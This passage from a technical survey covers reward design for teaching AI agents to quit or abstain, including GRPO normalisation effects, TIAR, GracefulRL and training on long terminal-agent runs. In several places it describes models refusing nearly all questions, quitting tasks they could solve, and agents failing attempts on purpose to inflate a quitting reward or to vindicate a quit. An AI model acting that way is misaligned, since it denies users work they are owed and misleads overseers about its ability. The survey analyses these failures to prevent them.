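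When a time limit exists only to make training practical, Pardo and colleagues recommend crediting the agent with the estimated value of its unfinished state instead of zero. They trained a simulated one-legged robot this way in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. By contrast, a coding agent that gets zero reward whenever training cuts it off at 30 calls will learn to avoid approaches that need 40, even if its users would allow 60.

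Stopping attempts that seem doomed during training carries a similar risk. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ends mathematics attempts that appear to have failed and scores them as failures. The resulting model scored 46.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 45.3% for standard training. But if this method stops an attempt that would have succeeded, the model learns to avoid reasoning that would have worked.

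### Effects of the training algorithm

Two developers can use the same reward and still get different behaviour. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which compares its reward $R_i$ with the group's average $\bar R$ and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

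$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for the task (a positive advantage) and less likely if it is below. If every attempt at a task fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from it, though these are the tasks on which it most needs to learn to quit. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) adds that a pass-or-fail reward gives zero both to a failed run that found the faulty module and to one that browsed unrelated files. It proposes scoring unfinished runs against a list of criteria for each task.

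A reward for quitting helps only if the model sometimes quits. A model that quits 1% of the time will quit at least once in only 8% of groups of eight attempts. *Knowing When to Quit: Diagnosing and Training LLMs to Abort Futile Reasoning* (2026, not the paper by Davidov and colleagues) therefore creates examples of quitting by copying failed attempts and replacing the final answer with a refusal. The refusal earns 0, while the wrong answer earns −1. Because the refusal comes after all the reasoning, this trains the model to withhold a bad answer but not to stop sooner.

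GRPO can also exaggerate a small reward for quitting. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail and one quits. The advantage of quitting is then about 2.6 whether it earns 0.5 or 0.05, because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels the size of the reward. The size matters only in groups that also contain a success. The same division gives rare successes more influence, since a single success among eight attempts has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success when four of eight succeed. An unlikely success therefore strongly encourages the model to keep trying when its chances are low.

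GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a bias. If two failed attempts both have an advantage of −1, each token in a 100-token attempt gets −0.01, while each token in a 1,000-token attempt gets −0.001. Among successful attempts, tokens in shorter ones are reinforced more strongly. The model therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. When the researchers removed both divisions, a small model trained on mathematics gave much shorter wrong answers. Five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method, also divided by length, although PPO's formula doesn't.

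A bonus for short answers may not solve the problem. When every attempt in a group fails, their rewards differ only by the bonus, so training may reward a wrong answer for being short, as *EFRame* (2025) warns.

### Rewards that depend on difficulty

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from the reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, but object that its threshold of 0.5 treats all questions as equally difficult. They estimate a question's difficulty from the group of attempts at it. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that are right, leaving out abstentions, they add $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention. With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, $\hat p$ is 1/6, and the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.71 to 1.37. With five right answers, one wrong one and the same two abstentions, it falls from −0.71 to −1.37.

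But the addition is zero when $\hat p$ is 0.5 and changes sign there, so it strengthens the original reward's incentives without moving the threshold. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TIAR scored higher than the original reward on only 17 of 31 test sets. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, so a split this close to even could be due to chance. They also tested only single questions, not decisions in the middle of a long task.

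In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing made the model refuse 99.9% of the questions. GRPO's division by $\sigma$ may help explain this, because in any group without a right answer the tiny reward counted as much as a large one. The near-total refusal didn't occur when the model had first learned to imitate a stronger model's searches.

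Their own method sets the reward for refusing at $1-p^{\gamma}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the question before this training and $\gamma$ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when $p$ is below 0.5 if $\gamma = 1$, but only when $p$ is below about 0.25 if $\gamma = 0.2$.

To prevent constant refusal, the method also lowers the reward for refusing when the model refuses more than an expected share of the questions in a batch. The reward reaches −1 if the model refuses every question. If the expected share is 25% and the model refuses 62.5% of the questions, it is halfway between the expected share and constant refusal. A reward of 0.45 then falls halfway to −1, which is about −0.28. Refusing now earns less than a wrong answer, so for a while the model learns to guess even on hopeless questions.

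| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for refusing | 552 | 12 | 436 |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 488 | 239 | 273 |
| Reward that varies by question, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 529 | 192 | 279 |

*Results after the model had first imitated a stronger one, calculated from the rates that Zhang and colleagues report.*

With the varying reward, the model gave 23 fewer right answers and 157 fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 15% of the benefit from a right one. The training questions included none that the model had failed in every trial run, although those are the clearest cases for refusing.

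### Avoiding collapse by changing the objective

Arora and colleagues found a similar collapse in a maze. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and a smaller reward $c$ for walking to a nearby safe square. With a standard training method, the agent stopped trying to solve the maze at every tested $c$ of 0.3 or more, and it stopped using the safe square at 0.1. Once an agent almost always does the same thing, it has few other outcomes to learn from, so it may never recover.

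Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the chances of success and error on a task. The first term falls without limit as success becomes less likely, which keeps the agent from abandoning the task completely. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and the agent can't tell in advance which attempts will work. If $q$ is above $c$, the agent should always try. If it is below $c$, the agent should try a share $(1-c)/(1-q)$ of the time. With $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$, it should try 22% of the time, although under the ordinary reward it should never try. These extra attempts produce more errors but give the agent practice.

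On AIME problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GracefulRL gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at $c = 0$ and 8.9% of the time at $c = 0.8$, where its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. The same model learned five levels of caution, each set by its own instruction, so a user can choose the threshold later. Arora and colleagues didn't test agents on coding or other long tasks.

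### Learning persistence from examples

Many agents learn by imitating a stronger model's runs, so the length of those examples can also affect persistence. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same command-line runs, cut off at a different length for each version. They then gave each version eight attempts at every Terminal-Bench task.

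| Tokens kept from each run | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 24 | 78 | 10 hours |
| 8K | 25 | 97 | 22 hours |
| 12K | 29 | 111 | 35 hours |
| 16K | 26 | 110 | 51 hours |

*From Dang and colleagues.*

The model trained on 4K-token examples often stopped too soon. On a web-scraping task, it identified the bug but labeled it acceptable or edited the wrong file. Short examples leave out most of the later steps in which the stronger model recovers from errors. On a task where the first build of an old program always fails, the success rate rose from two in eight with 4K-token examples to seven in eight with 16K-token examples.

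At 16K, the model sometimes persisted too long. Its successful runs averaged 12.7 steps, compared with 10.8 at 12K. On the web-scraping task, it often had a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting problem. A reward for giving up wouldn't correct this, because the model failed to stop after succeeding. The evidence that 16K is too long is weak, though, since the number of successful attempts hardly changed from 12K.

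Long examples worked better as a second stage of training. A model trained first at 8K tokens and then on the longer runs at 16K succeeded in 123 attempts instead of 110, although it also got extra passes through the long runs.

### What a reward can't fix

A better reward can help an agent that recognises failure but has never been rewarded for acting on it. It helps less if the agent cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones. If such an agent would succeed on half of the tasks, its best policy changes from never quitting to always quitting as the reward for quitting rises from 0.49 to 0.51. No fixed reward makes it quit only the hard tasks. Always quitting can therefore be the correct response to a reward, given what the agent knows.

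A reward for quitting can also keep a weak model from improving early in training. If the model succeeds 5% of the time and quitting earns 0.2, quitting is the better choice for now, but a model that always quits gets no practice at the task. Developers should teach the task first, or tie the reward for quitting to the model's current ability.

Comparing right and wrong answers can show whether training changed more than the threshold. In the search study, the agent trained with the varying reward gave 41 more right answers per 1,000 questions than the one trained with the fixed reward, and only 6 more wrong ones. If the only difference were that it answered 47 more questions of the kind the other agent refused, it would be unlikely to get 41 of them right. It was probably better at choosing which questions to refuse, or at searching.

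Developers can also train the estimates directly. One method rewards a model for right answers and for stating confidence levels that earn a good Brier score. The harness then applies a threshold to the stated confidence. On mathematics problems, GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than this method. But a stated probability, unlike a simple refusal, can also help a harness decide whether to restart or hand over.

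### Gaming a reward for quitting

Quitting usually takes less work than solving a task, so an agent may quit tasks it could do. When Arora and colleagues used standard training with a smaller reward for unfinished Minesweeper boards than for wins, the model always settled for the smaller reward, so it ended up with no wins and no errors.

Tying the reward to difficulty gives agents another way to game it. In TIAR, every wrong answer in a group increases the advantage of abstaining, so an agent could make a task look harder by failing some attempts on purpose. Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce this behavior, because each deliberate failure receives a reward of −1, but an agent that understood the scheme might do it. Measuring success rates beforehand prevents this during training, but the measurements become outdated. At $\gamma = 1$, refusing a question with an initial success rate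 of 0.2 earns a reward of 0.8. An agent that has since learned to answer it correctly 60% of the time would still do better to refuse.

Rewards for reporting confidence honestly have a similar weakness. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) reward a model for saying "sure" when at least half of its sampled answers agree and "unsure" otherwise. A model could earn this reward by giving the same wrong answer every time and saying "sure", so they add a separate reward for correct answers.

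Finishing a random sample of the tasks an agent abandoned would reveal unnecessary quitting, just as finishing a sample of the runs a harness aborted would reveal unnecessary aborts. If a copy of the agent finishes the tasks, it should be rewarded only for success. If it were also rewarded for showing that the decision to quit was right, it might fail deliberately.
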